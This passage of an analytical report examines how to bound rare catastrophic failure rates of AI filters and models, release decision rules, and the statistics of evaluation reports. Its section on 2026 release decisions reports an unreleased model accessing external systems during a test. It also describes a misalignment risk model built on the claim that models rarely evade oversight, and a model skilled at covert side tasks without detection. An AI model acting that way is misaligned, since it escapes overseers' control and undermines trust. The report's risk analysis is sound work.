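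Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* using Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. An assessor who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for some period without failing should give it only about an even chance of running for the same period again. By that reasoning, a filter that has passed 10,000 tests without the failure has about a 1% chance of handling a million requests without it. Littlewood and Strigini argued that other evidence, such as a careful development process or the good record of earlier products, raises confidence only modestly.

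Conservative Bayesian inference is a partial reply. Assessors often know something before testing starts, but can't state a full probability distribution for the failure rate. The method asks for one limited belief and assumes the worst about everything else. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions*, developed a version that starts from the probability that a program has no relevant fault at all. Call this probability θ and suppose that otherwise the failure rate is x. After n clean tests, the expected failure rate is

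(1 − θ) × x × (1 − x)^n / [θ + (1 − θ) × (1 − x)^n]

The assessor then uses the failure rate x that makes this largest, which is slightly above 1/n when θ is high. A much higher rate would probably have shown up in the tests, and a much lower one would add little expected loss. The table shows how many clean tests bring the expected loss from the filter's 1,000,000-unit failure down to 0.0388.

| Prior belief that the failure cannot happen | Clean tests needed |
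|---|---|
| 50% | 7.2 million |
| 90% | 1.0 million |
| 99% | 95,000 |

These are far fewer than 77 million. A factor of three in the reduction comes from bounding an average instead of taking a 95% upper limit, and the rest comes from the prior belief. For a short program that shuts down a reactor, a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification could justify a strong prior belief. A language model that already fails on many inputs gives much less reason to think that a particular kind of failure is impossible. The method therefore helps more with Littlewood and Strigini's simpler cases than with AI systems.

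### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Other routes to a very small probability, such as a physical theory or a chain of engineering arguments, rely on the reasoning being sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, split the probability of a catastrophe accordingly:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the analysis is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

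Suppose a report gives the probability of a catastrophe as one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a one in 1,000 chance that the catastrophe happens. Those chances multiply to one in a million, so the reader's estimate should be about 1,000 times the report's. Lowering the report's figure would barely change the reader's estimate, because the possibility of a flaw keeps it at one in a million or higher.

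Serious flaws in scientific work are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 1 to 10 of every 1,000 biomedical papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. In 1954, the American nuclear test Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

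Their main case is the safety of particle colliders, which critics feared might create a black hole or a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk from an American collider below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed a real gap in the argument. It relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but anyone able to check that must live on a planet that has survived, whatever the odds were. Correcting for this still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

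For the later Large Hadron Collider, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10^−40. A figure that small is negligible in the formula, so the answer depends entirely on how likely the physics is to be wrong.

Ord and colleagues answer several objections. One is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the risk is lower. That is fair for a moderate estimate, but when an estimate is close to zero, almost any replacement is higher. Another is that the floor can never disappear because no argument is ever certain, but it can still fall a long way. If a second, independent argument also has one chance in 1,000 of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the floor in the example drops from one in a million to one in a billion. They also apply the argument to their own paper. If there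 is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure should stand, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million, 100 times the report's.

The weak point is the probability of catastrophe if the analysis is flawed. A mistake in a safety argument returns the reader to whatever was reasonable to believe without the argument, and is not itself evidence of danger. Ord and colleagues concede that nobody has much idea of this probability for the Large Hadron Collider, yet they ask for a substantive argument before anyone sets it below 0.15%. A physicist could reply that 0.15% needs an argument too. So there is a floor on the overall probability of catastrophe, but its value is often a matter of opinion.

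AI developers can at least see that their analyses contain errors. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the gap lasted eleven months and that the company hadn't noticed it earlier. As a result, Anthropic revised its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons, although the new rating is no higher than "low".

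Even a small doubt about an analysis can account for most of the expected loss. If an analyst estimates that the filter will fail catastrophically once in a billion requests, the expected loss from that failure is 0.001 per request. A 1% chance that the analysis is flawed and the true rate is one in 100,000 adds 0.1 per request, more than twice the loss from all the ordinary errors.

### Four decision rules

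Suppose the filter's operator wants to let its model act on requests as well as answer them. The new feature would gain 0.5 per request over 12 million requests a year. One kind of failure would cause a loss of 1,000,000. The operator's best estimate is that this failure would happen once in ten million requests, but anything from once in a billion to once in a million is plausible. Four common rules give different answers.

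| Rule | Calculation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected loss | Expected loss of 0.1 per request, against a gain of 0.5 | Release |
| Cap the probability of catastrophe at 1% a year | 70% chance of at least one in a year | Do not release |
| Minimise the worst case over plausible probabilities | Expected loss of up to 1 per request, against a gain of 0.5 | Do not release |
| Start with limited exposure | At most a 1% chance of a catastrophe in the first 10,000 requests | Release to a few users |

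Minimising expected loss is the only one of the four rules that fully weighs the benefits, and withholding a useful system can also do harm. Critics say that nobody knows the probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, replies that risk management can't avoid rough, contested probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options. But here the decision reverses if the probability is five times the best estimate, which is well within the plausible range. The rule also relies on gains eventually making up for losses. A company that goes bankrupt at the first catastrophe never collects the later gains, and nothing can make up for large-scale loss of human life. The operator can assign a larger loss to such outcomes, but the decision then depends even more on a probability it can't measure.

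A cap on the probability of catastrophe suits irreversible losses because no benefit can justify exceeding it. It also spares the operator from assigning a value to every kind of disaster. But it treats a failure that kills 100 people the same as one that kills a million, and it can forbid a system that would prevent more harm than it causes. Compliance is also hard to show, because staying below 1% a year over 12 million requests requires a failure rate below about one in 1.2 billion, which takes about 3.6 billion tests without a failure to establish. Even if the operator complies, a 1% annual cap allows up to a 39% chance of catastrophe over 50 years.

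When the evidence can't distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, planning for the worst plausible probability keeps operators from relying on a convenient guess. But they must still decide the highest probability that counts as plausible. An upper limit of one in 100,000 can block almost anything, while one in ten million can allow the feature. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a claimed loss is so enormous that it outweighs everything else, however improbable it is. Ord and colleagues respond that when there is no plausible mechanism, the risks of acting and not acting cancel out, because dropping a pencil is no more likely to destroy the world than not dropping it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that the probabilities people assign to an AI disaster are far from tiny. Neither reply explains how an operator should set the upper limit for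 a specific product.

Limited exposure reduces the number of chances to fail while the operator is still learning. It can reveal common failures, near misses and kinds of misuse that nobody thought to test, but it reveals little about the rarest failures. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes three million requests without a failure, or 25 years at 10,000 requests a month. Early users may also be more careful or less hostile than later ones, and some losses, such as the theft of a model's weights, can be catastrophic even if they happen only once.

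Expected loss is the best of these rules for recoverable losses whose probabilities are reasonably well known. When the plausible range includes the probability at which the decision reverses, as it does here, the operator has better reason to limit exposure and severity before expanding. A small release with strict permissions lowers the loss under every probability in the range. If the loss would be irreversible and nothing can limit it, a cap is easier to defend than an average, even though tests alone can't show that the system meets the cap.

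### How OpenAI and Anthropic decided in 2026

Both companies based their release decisions mainly on capability thresholds, which describe what a model would need to be able to do to create a serious danger. They judged the remaining risk in words and used numbers mostly in the tests that informed those judgements.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. The company doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, then judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, without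 a maximum probability of harm to apply.

In September 2026, OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines this level for cybersecurity as the ability, given the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The definition covers what a model can do, but not how often anyone would use it for an attack or how much damage would result. Thresholds can also apply before release. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run to strengthen safeguards, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a test.

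According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, the company contains models in isolated environments during research, tests and monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and adds protection against misuse for public release. These safeguards limit exposure, and how much protection the layers add depends on whether they fail independently. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes structured, evidence-based arguments about risk as an aspiration, and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

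OpenAI's separate framework for legal compliance counts a risk as systemic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. These figures are the minimum for a catastrophe, and if losses are heavy-tailed, most of the expected harm could come from incidents far above them.

Anthropic uses thresholds in much the same way. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 considers two levels of danger from chemical and biological weapons. At the lower level, a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. At the higher level, it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two virology tasks where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. Anthropic says it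 is hard to be fully confident that a model has crossed the lower threshold, but it treats Mythos 5.1 as if it had, which resembles planning for the worst plausible case. It concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had not reached the higher level.

Fable and Mythos are names for one model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted people and organisations get Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November release. This arrangement limits exposure by user as well as by number of requests, which makes sense when the main danger is deliberate misuse.

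With a threshold, a developer can test for a capability without estimating how many attackers exist or how competent they are. But results near the threshold still require judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that version 5.2 stayed below the higher biology threshold, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have crossed it. Mowshowitz disputes another decision, about models that speed up AI research. For version 5.1, Anthropic's test had been whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. Shortly before the 5.2 system card came out, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that research inside Anthropic had accelerated by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If the two measures are comparable, the best estimate is just below the threshold and the upper estimate is well above it,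 so the decision depends on which estimate the rule uses.

Anthropic comes closest to an expected-loss calculation in its analysis of misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the danger that such a model could use its access within an organisation to make a later catastrophe more likely. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that Anthropic divides the expected harm by type of misalignment and then into factors. Anthropic's main ratings are as follows.

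| Type of misalignment | Likelihood | Expected harm before mitigation | Would Anthropic prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | Observed | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | Not rated | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain contexts | Included in expected harm | Low | Likely |

This structure shows which claims matter most, but calculating an expected loss requires numerical probabilities. If a catastrophe would cost 1,000,000, the expected loss before any mitigation is 10,000 if "very unlikely" means 1%, but only 10 if it means one in 100,000.

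Many of the ratings also depend on a single claim, that models are unlikely to be good at evading Anthropic's oversight. The company treats the absence of observed sabotage as evidence that little is occurring, which is sound only if the company would notice sabotage. If the claim is wrong, several of the arguments fail together, so they don't lower the floor as independent arguments would. The next model, Mythos 5.1, weakened the claim slightly. Its system card describes it as among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, though the company judged that this didn't raise the overall risk. Anthropic had already raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August, after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

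Outside review can catch flaws that the original analysts miss. One example is METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Such a review can find gaps in the reasoning, but it is much less likely to find a false premise, such as the mistaken belief that a classifier is switched on.

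## What an evaluation report should tell a decision-maker

An operator choosing a model or a filter often relies on tests that someone else ran. The evaluation report has to let the operator combine the evaluator's knowledge of what the tests covered with their own knowledge of how much harm errors would cause. To do this, the operator needs the rate of each kind of error rather than a single accuracy score, along with the uncertainty in each rate and the changes in assumptions that would reverse the decision.

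The uncertainty comes from five sources.

| Source | Question about the invented filter | What reduces the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test cases | Would another 1,000 harmful requests give the same miss rate? | More test cases |
| Random outputs | Would the same request get a different result next time? | More answers per test case |
| Grader error | Did the grader label the requests correctly? | Human checks of the grader |
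| Difference from deployment | Do real requests resemble the test cases? | Cases from the deployment |
| Uncertain losses | Is a harmful pass really 19 times as bad as a wrongful block? | Evidence about harm, or a judgement about values |

More runs of the same kind reduce only the first two. If the grader is biased, a million test cases will give a very narrow interval around the wrong number.

### Standard errors and related questions

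The standard error is roughly how far a test score would typically move if the evaluator drew new questions from the same source. For an error rate p measured on n independent cases,

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If the filter misses 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, its miss rate is 10%, with a standard error of 0.95 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 8.1% to 11.9%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions with every score, which few developers did at the time.

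The formula is wrong when questions are related. The reading test DROP asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. The remedy is a clustered standard error. The evaluator subtracts the average score from each question's score, adds up these differences within each passage, and calculates

clustered standard error = √(sum over passages of (total difference in the passage)²) / n

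The differences for questions about the same passage mostly cancel if the questions are unrelated, but they add up to large totals if a model tends to get them all right or all wrong. In Miller's results for Anthropic models, accounting for this clustering raised the standard error on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. The standard error nearly doubled on MGSM, which translates the same 250 maths problems into several languages.

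Asking each question several times helps less than it may seem to. With K answers per question,

variance of the average score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

Asking a model the same questions repeatedly reduces only the variance from its answers changing between attempts, not the variance from which questions were chosen. For example, if the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question cut the total variance of the accuracy estimate by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. After a few repeats, an evaluator gains more from adding new questions.

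Miller also warns against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, just to get steadier scores. In one hypothetical case, this raises the average score from 67% to 75%. The higher score would mislead an operator who runs the model at the original temperature.

### Comparing two systems on the same cases

Suppose a second filter misses 80 of the same 1,000 harmful requests, compared with 100 for the first. Treating the two results as separate samples gives a difference of 2 points with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 4.5, so the second filter might be worse. But the filters probably miss many of the same requests. If both miss 70 of them, the first alone misses 30 and the second alone misses 10. The standard error of the difference then depends only on the 40 requests where the filters disagree, and the interval narrows to between 0.8 and 3.2 points.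 This extra precision requires no further testing, but the report has to compare the filters case by case, because an operator can't calculate the narrower interval from two separately published averages.

The same calculation works when each case is scored by its loss instead of as right or wrong. Here the second filter's lower miss rate reduces expected loss by 0.0038 per request, so that filter is better if it blocks at most about 0.4 percentage points more of the legitimate requests.

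Evaluators can also calculate in advance how many cases they need. Miller finds that, with plausible figures, detecting a 3-point difference four times out of five takes about 970 independent questions. Some evaluators save money by using only part of a benchmark, but the average score then depends on how difficult the chosen questions are (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025, *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*). Equally good models tested on different subsets may therefore get different scores.

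### Intervals for small samples

The usual interval can fail badly in small groups. If the filter misses 1 of 20 harmful requests in some language, the formula gives an interval from −4.6% to 14.6%, although a rate can't be negative. If the filter misses none, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 20 cases are too few to show that it never misses a harmful request.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every true rate that would put the observed result within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that true rate instead of the observed one. For k errors in n cases, the interval is

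(k + 1.92) / (n + 3.84) ± 1.96 / (n + 3.84) × √(k × (n − k) / n + 0.96)

The 95% Wilson interval is 0.9% to 23.6% for one miss in 20 cases, and 0% to 16.1% for no misses in 20. With hundreds of cases and a moderate error rate, the two methods give nearly the same interval. For 100 misses in 1,000 cases, the Wilson interval is 8.3% to 12.0%. The Wilson interval assumes that cases are independent, so it isn't valid for 20 rewordings of one request.

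### Which questions the score is about

An interval also depends on which questions the score is meant to describe. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The usual standard error suits generalized accuracy but is too large for benchmark accuracy, because the fixed questions involve no sampling. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark even when the evidence doesn't show that they differ on the wider population. A deployer needs at least the comparison on the wider population, which still covers only questions like those in the test.

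*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends considering hierarchical models. In a simple version, the log odds of a right answer equal the model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the difficulties come from a common distribution. The evaluator fits all the results together to estimate both ability and difficulty. In the paper's tests on 22 language models and three benchmarks, hierarchical models often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. They require extra assumptions, which the evaluator has to check and disclose.

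Hierarchical statistical models also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, solving word problems about tables and judging whether arguments were valid. They were more consistent on each table problem than on each argument, but their scores varied more between table problems.

This distinction can change a deployment decision. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests. The first always misses the same 10%, while the second has a 10% chance of missing any harmful request each time it is sent. Someone who sends the same harmful request ten times has about a 65% chance of getting it past the second filter at least once, but the first filter will block 90% of harmful requests however often they are sent.

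### Correcting for grader errors

Automated graders make mistakes, and an evaluator who knows how often can correct the measured rate. If a grader flags a share s of harmful cases and a share f of legitimate ones, then

share flagged = true rate × s + (1 − true rate) × f

true rate = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the filter's operator estimates the base rate of harmful requests by having a grader label 20,000 random requests from its logs. The grader flags 378 of them, or 1.89%. In earlier checks, it caught 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate ones. The corrected base rate is therefore (1.89% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 1%, a little over half the uncorrected figure.

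The accuracy of the correction depends on how accurately the grader's error rates are estimated. If the 1% false-alarm rate, f, comes from 10 false alarms in 1,000 human-checked legitimate requests, its 95% interval is 0.5% to 1.8%. The ends of that interval give base rates of about 1.5% and 0.07%, a range of more than twentyfold. Running the grader on another million requests would barely narrow this range, because the uncertainty is in f. If the estimate of f is too high, the correction can give a negative base rate.

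For a rare event, it is often better to have people check everything the grader flagged. If they confirm 180 of the 378 flagged requests as harmful, and the grader catches 90% of harmful requests, the estimate is 180 / 0.9 = 200 harmful requests in 20,000, or 1%. The sampling interval is 0.9% to 1.2%, assuming the 90% catch rate is accurate.

*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the EU), tells evaluators to check automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. It also suggests prediction-powered inference, which corrects the grader's average score by adding the average difference between human and automated grades on a random sample that both have graded. This method doesn't require separate estimates of s and f, but it needs a large human-graded sample when failures are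 rare.

### What official texts ask for

The International Network's guide asks for standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (their Bayesian equivalent). It also asks for records of the model version, its settings and whether its safeguards were on. Evaluators should report any signs that the model recognised the test. For risk assessment, the guide suggests worst-case statistics instead of averages. But interpreting results is outside its scope, so it doesn't explain how to get from an error rate to a decision.

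NIST is preparing guidance that may help with that step. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft with a section on analysing and reporting results, and invited comments from people who use evaluation reports, including procurement specialists. In August, NIST (2026) introduced a framework for assessing an AI system's real-world impact.

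The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to expressing risk as expected loss. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models estimate "the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk. They can express the estimate as a score such as "moderate", as a pair such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", or as numerical ranges for the probability and the damage in euros. Only the numerical form gives an expected loss, and the resulting range can be very wide. For example, a probability of 0.1% to 1% and damage of €10 million to €1 billion give an expected loss of €10,000 to €10 million.

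The Code is more demanding about uncertainty. Developers have to add a safety margin for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. They must also explain their assumptions about how people will use the model, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. Under the Code, a large enough sample and a measure of statistical power are signs of internal validity. Developers can address external validity by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world.

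Few deployers will benefit directly. The Code is voluntary, and its drafters assumed that the systemic-risk rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Developers send their reports to the EU's AI Office, and the chapter covers models, not the systems other companies build with them. The operator of the hypothetical filter would have to ask its supplier for the same information.

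### A one-page report for the filter

The operator is deciding whether to use the filter or pass every request. A useful report begins with error rates by type and group, here with Wilson intervals.

| | Cases | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% | 8.3–12.0% |
| – in English | 900 | 75 | 8.3% | 6.7–10.3% |
| – in Spanish | 100 | 25 | 25.0% | 17.5–34.3% |
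| Legitimate requests blocked | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% | 1.7–2.3% |
| – in English | 9,000 | 162 | 1.8% | 1.5–2.1% |
| – in Spanish | 1,000 | 38 | 3.8% | 2.8–5.2% |

The report then gives the expected loss per request for each policy, counting a wrongful block as a loss of 1. Net benefit would rank the two policies in the same order.

| Loss from a harmful pass | Base rate | Use the filter | Pass everything |
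|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1% | 0.039 | 0.190 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 9 | 1% | 0.029 | 0.090 |
| 49 | 1% | 0.069 | 0.490 |
| 19 | 0.1% | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| 19 | 5% | 0.114 | 0.950 |

The remaining items fit in a short list.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Sampling interval for the first loss, 0.039 | 0.034–0.043 |
| Answer rate | 100% as tested; about 96% if the filter refers doubtful requests, which lowers the loss to 0.021 if reviewers make no mistakes |
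| Severe failures | None in 10,000 separate random requests; 95% upper bound of 300 per million |
| Not tested | Other languages, long conversations, users who reword a blocked request |
| Passing everything becomes better if | a harmful pass is less than 2.2 times as bad as a wrongful block, or the base rate is below 0.12%, or the filter blocks more than 17% of legitimate requests |

Sampling error is a minor concern here because the whole interval for the filter's loss is far below 0.190. Uncertainty about the base rate matters more. An operator with only the grader's corrected estimate of 0.07% to 1.5% couldn't rule out a rate below 0.12%. The operator could settle the question by checking the 378 flagged requests, but not by running another 10,000 test cases of the same kind.

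Each reversal point in the last row changes only one assumption, but two smaller changes can together reverse the decision. If a harmful pass is 5 times as bad as a wrongful block and the base rate is 0.4%, passing everything is slightly better than using the filter, although neither change alone would be enough. The loss figures also apply only to the threshold used in the test. If harmful requests become rarer or less damaging, the operator could raise the threshold, and the filter might again be worth using.

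The Spanish results come from only 100 harmful requests, but they are clear enough to act on. The filter's expected loss is 0.085 for Spanish requests and 0.034 for English ones, so it still helps Spanish speakers but needs improvement.

The report supports using the filter rather than no filter, but its severe-failure entry gives an upper bound of 300 failures per million requests, which is far too high to show that the service is safe from a catastrophic failure.

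### Who should set the costs

Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, proposes separating the choice of how to weigh errors from the analysis of the data. The institution sets a parameter for its tolerance of false alarms relative to misses, and the evaluator uses data to find the corresponding threshold.

The separation is sensible, but the proposed measures introduce their own value judgement. They suit cases where the loss from a miss rises roughly in inverse proportion to the base rate. If the base rate of harmful requests fell from 1% to 0.1%, the loss assigned to the filter passing one would rise from 19 to 190. That may be reasonable for a bank regulator, who would be alarmed by a default in a supposedly safe portfolio, but a harmful request does the same damage however rare such requests are.

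The deployer usually knows most about how much loss an error causes, because it knows its users and what they do with the output. But it may not bear all of that loss. Suppose the deployer loses only 2 from each harmful pass and other people lose the remaining 17. Counting only its own losses, it should switch the filter off, since its expected loss per request is 0.020 without the filter and 0.022 with it. Counting everyone's losses, switching it off would raise the expected loss by about 0.15 per request. A deployer can also choose a convenient cost ratio after seeing the results.

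The deployer should probably decide how large a loss to assign to each outcome, including losses to other people, and write these figures down before the test. Where outsiders bear most of the harm, a regulator or a contract should set minimum values for their losses. In any case, the evaluator should publish expected losses for a wide range of ratios between the figures, so that anyone who disagrees with the deployer can find the result for their own.

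When a contract limits the error rate, the losses from wrong decisions also determine how much statistical doubt to accept. In *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*, Jiang and Yang (2026) study factories that approve a production process from a small sample of parts. If the true quality is exactly at the required level, comparing the estimate with the requirement approves the process about half the time. They require the estimate to exceed the requirement by k standard errors, where k depends on how much worse a wrong approval is than a wrong rejection. If a wrong approval is 19 times as bad, the chance that the process falls short must be at most 5%, and k is 1.64. If it is 5 times as bad, k is 0.97.

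Suppose a contract allows the filter to miss at most 11% of harmful requests. The estimate of 10% is 1.05 standard errors below the limit, so the customer should approve the filter if the loss from a wrong approval is 5 times the loss from a wrong rejection, but not if it is 19 times as large. This rule assumes that a wrong approval causes the same loss however far the true rate is above the limit. That can be true of a breach of contract, but the filter's ordinary losses grow in proportion to its miss rate, so for those the operator can compare expected losses.

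### Registering forecasts before release

The International Network considers preregistration best practice. Evaluators document and approve their experiments and draft reports before they start work on the model, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. A developer can go further and register a forecast of how the system will behave in use, then score it after release, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4. This is useful because the European Commission's Code lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the things a safety margin should take into account, and nobody can know that accuracy unless someone has recorded and checked earlier forecasts.

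The filter's supplier could forecast that it will block 2.88% of requests, and that 31% of blocked requests and 0.103% of passed requests will be harmful. The operator can check the block rate by counting. Labelling 500 blocked requests would check the 31% to within about 4 points. The 0.103% is much harder to check, because 500 passed requests would probably include at most one harmful request. The operator would have to label about 100,000 to measure that rate to within a fifth of its value. Missed requests account for about half the filter's expected loss, so if the operator didn't score that forecast, about half the expected loss would go unchecked.

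A forecaster can avoid being wrong by giving a very wide range, so the score should penalise width. One standard score for a 95% interval is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower is better. If the filter blocks 2.9% of requests, a forecast of 2.5% to 3.3% scores 0.8 and a forecast of 0% to 10% scores 10. The score also penalises false precision, since a forecast of 3.0% to 3.2% misses by 0.1 and scores 0.2 + 40 × 0.1 = 4.2.

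Registering forecasts has drawbacks. A developer that forecasts a problem may fix it before release, which makes a useful forecast look wrong. The forecast should therefore name the exact version and safeguards it covers, and the developer should register a new one after any change. Publishing forecasts of weaknesses could also help attackers, but the developer can deposit them with a regulator or an outside evaluator until after the release. These problems are manageable for common errors, and the record of past forecasts would show deployers how far to trust the next one from the same source. The record is much weaker evidence for the rarest failures, because a forecast of one failure in a billion requests may never receive a meaningful score.
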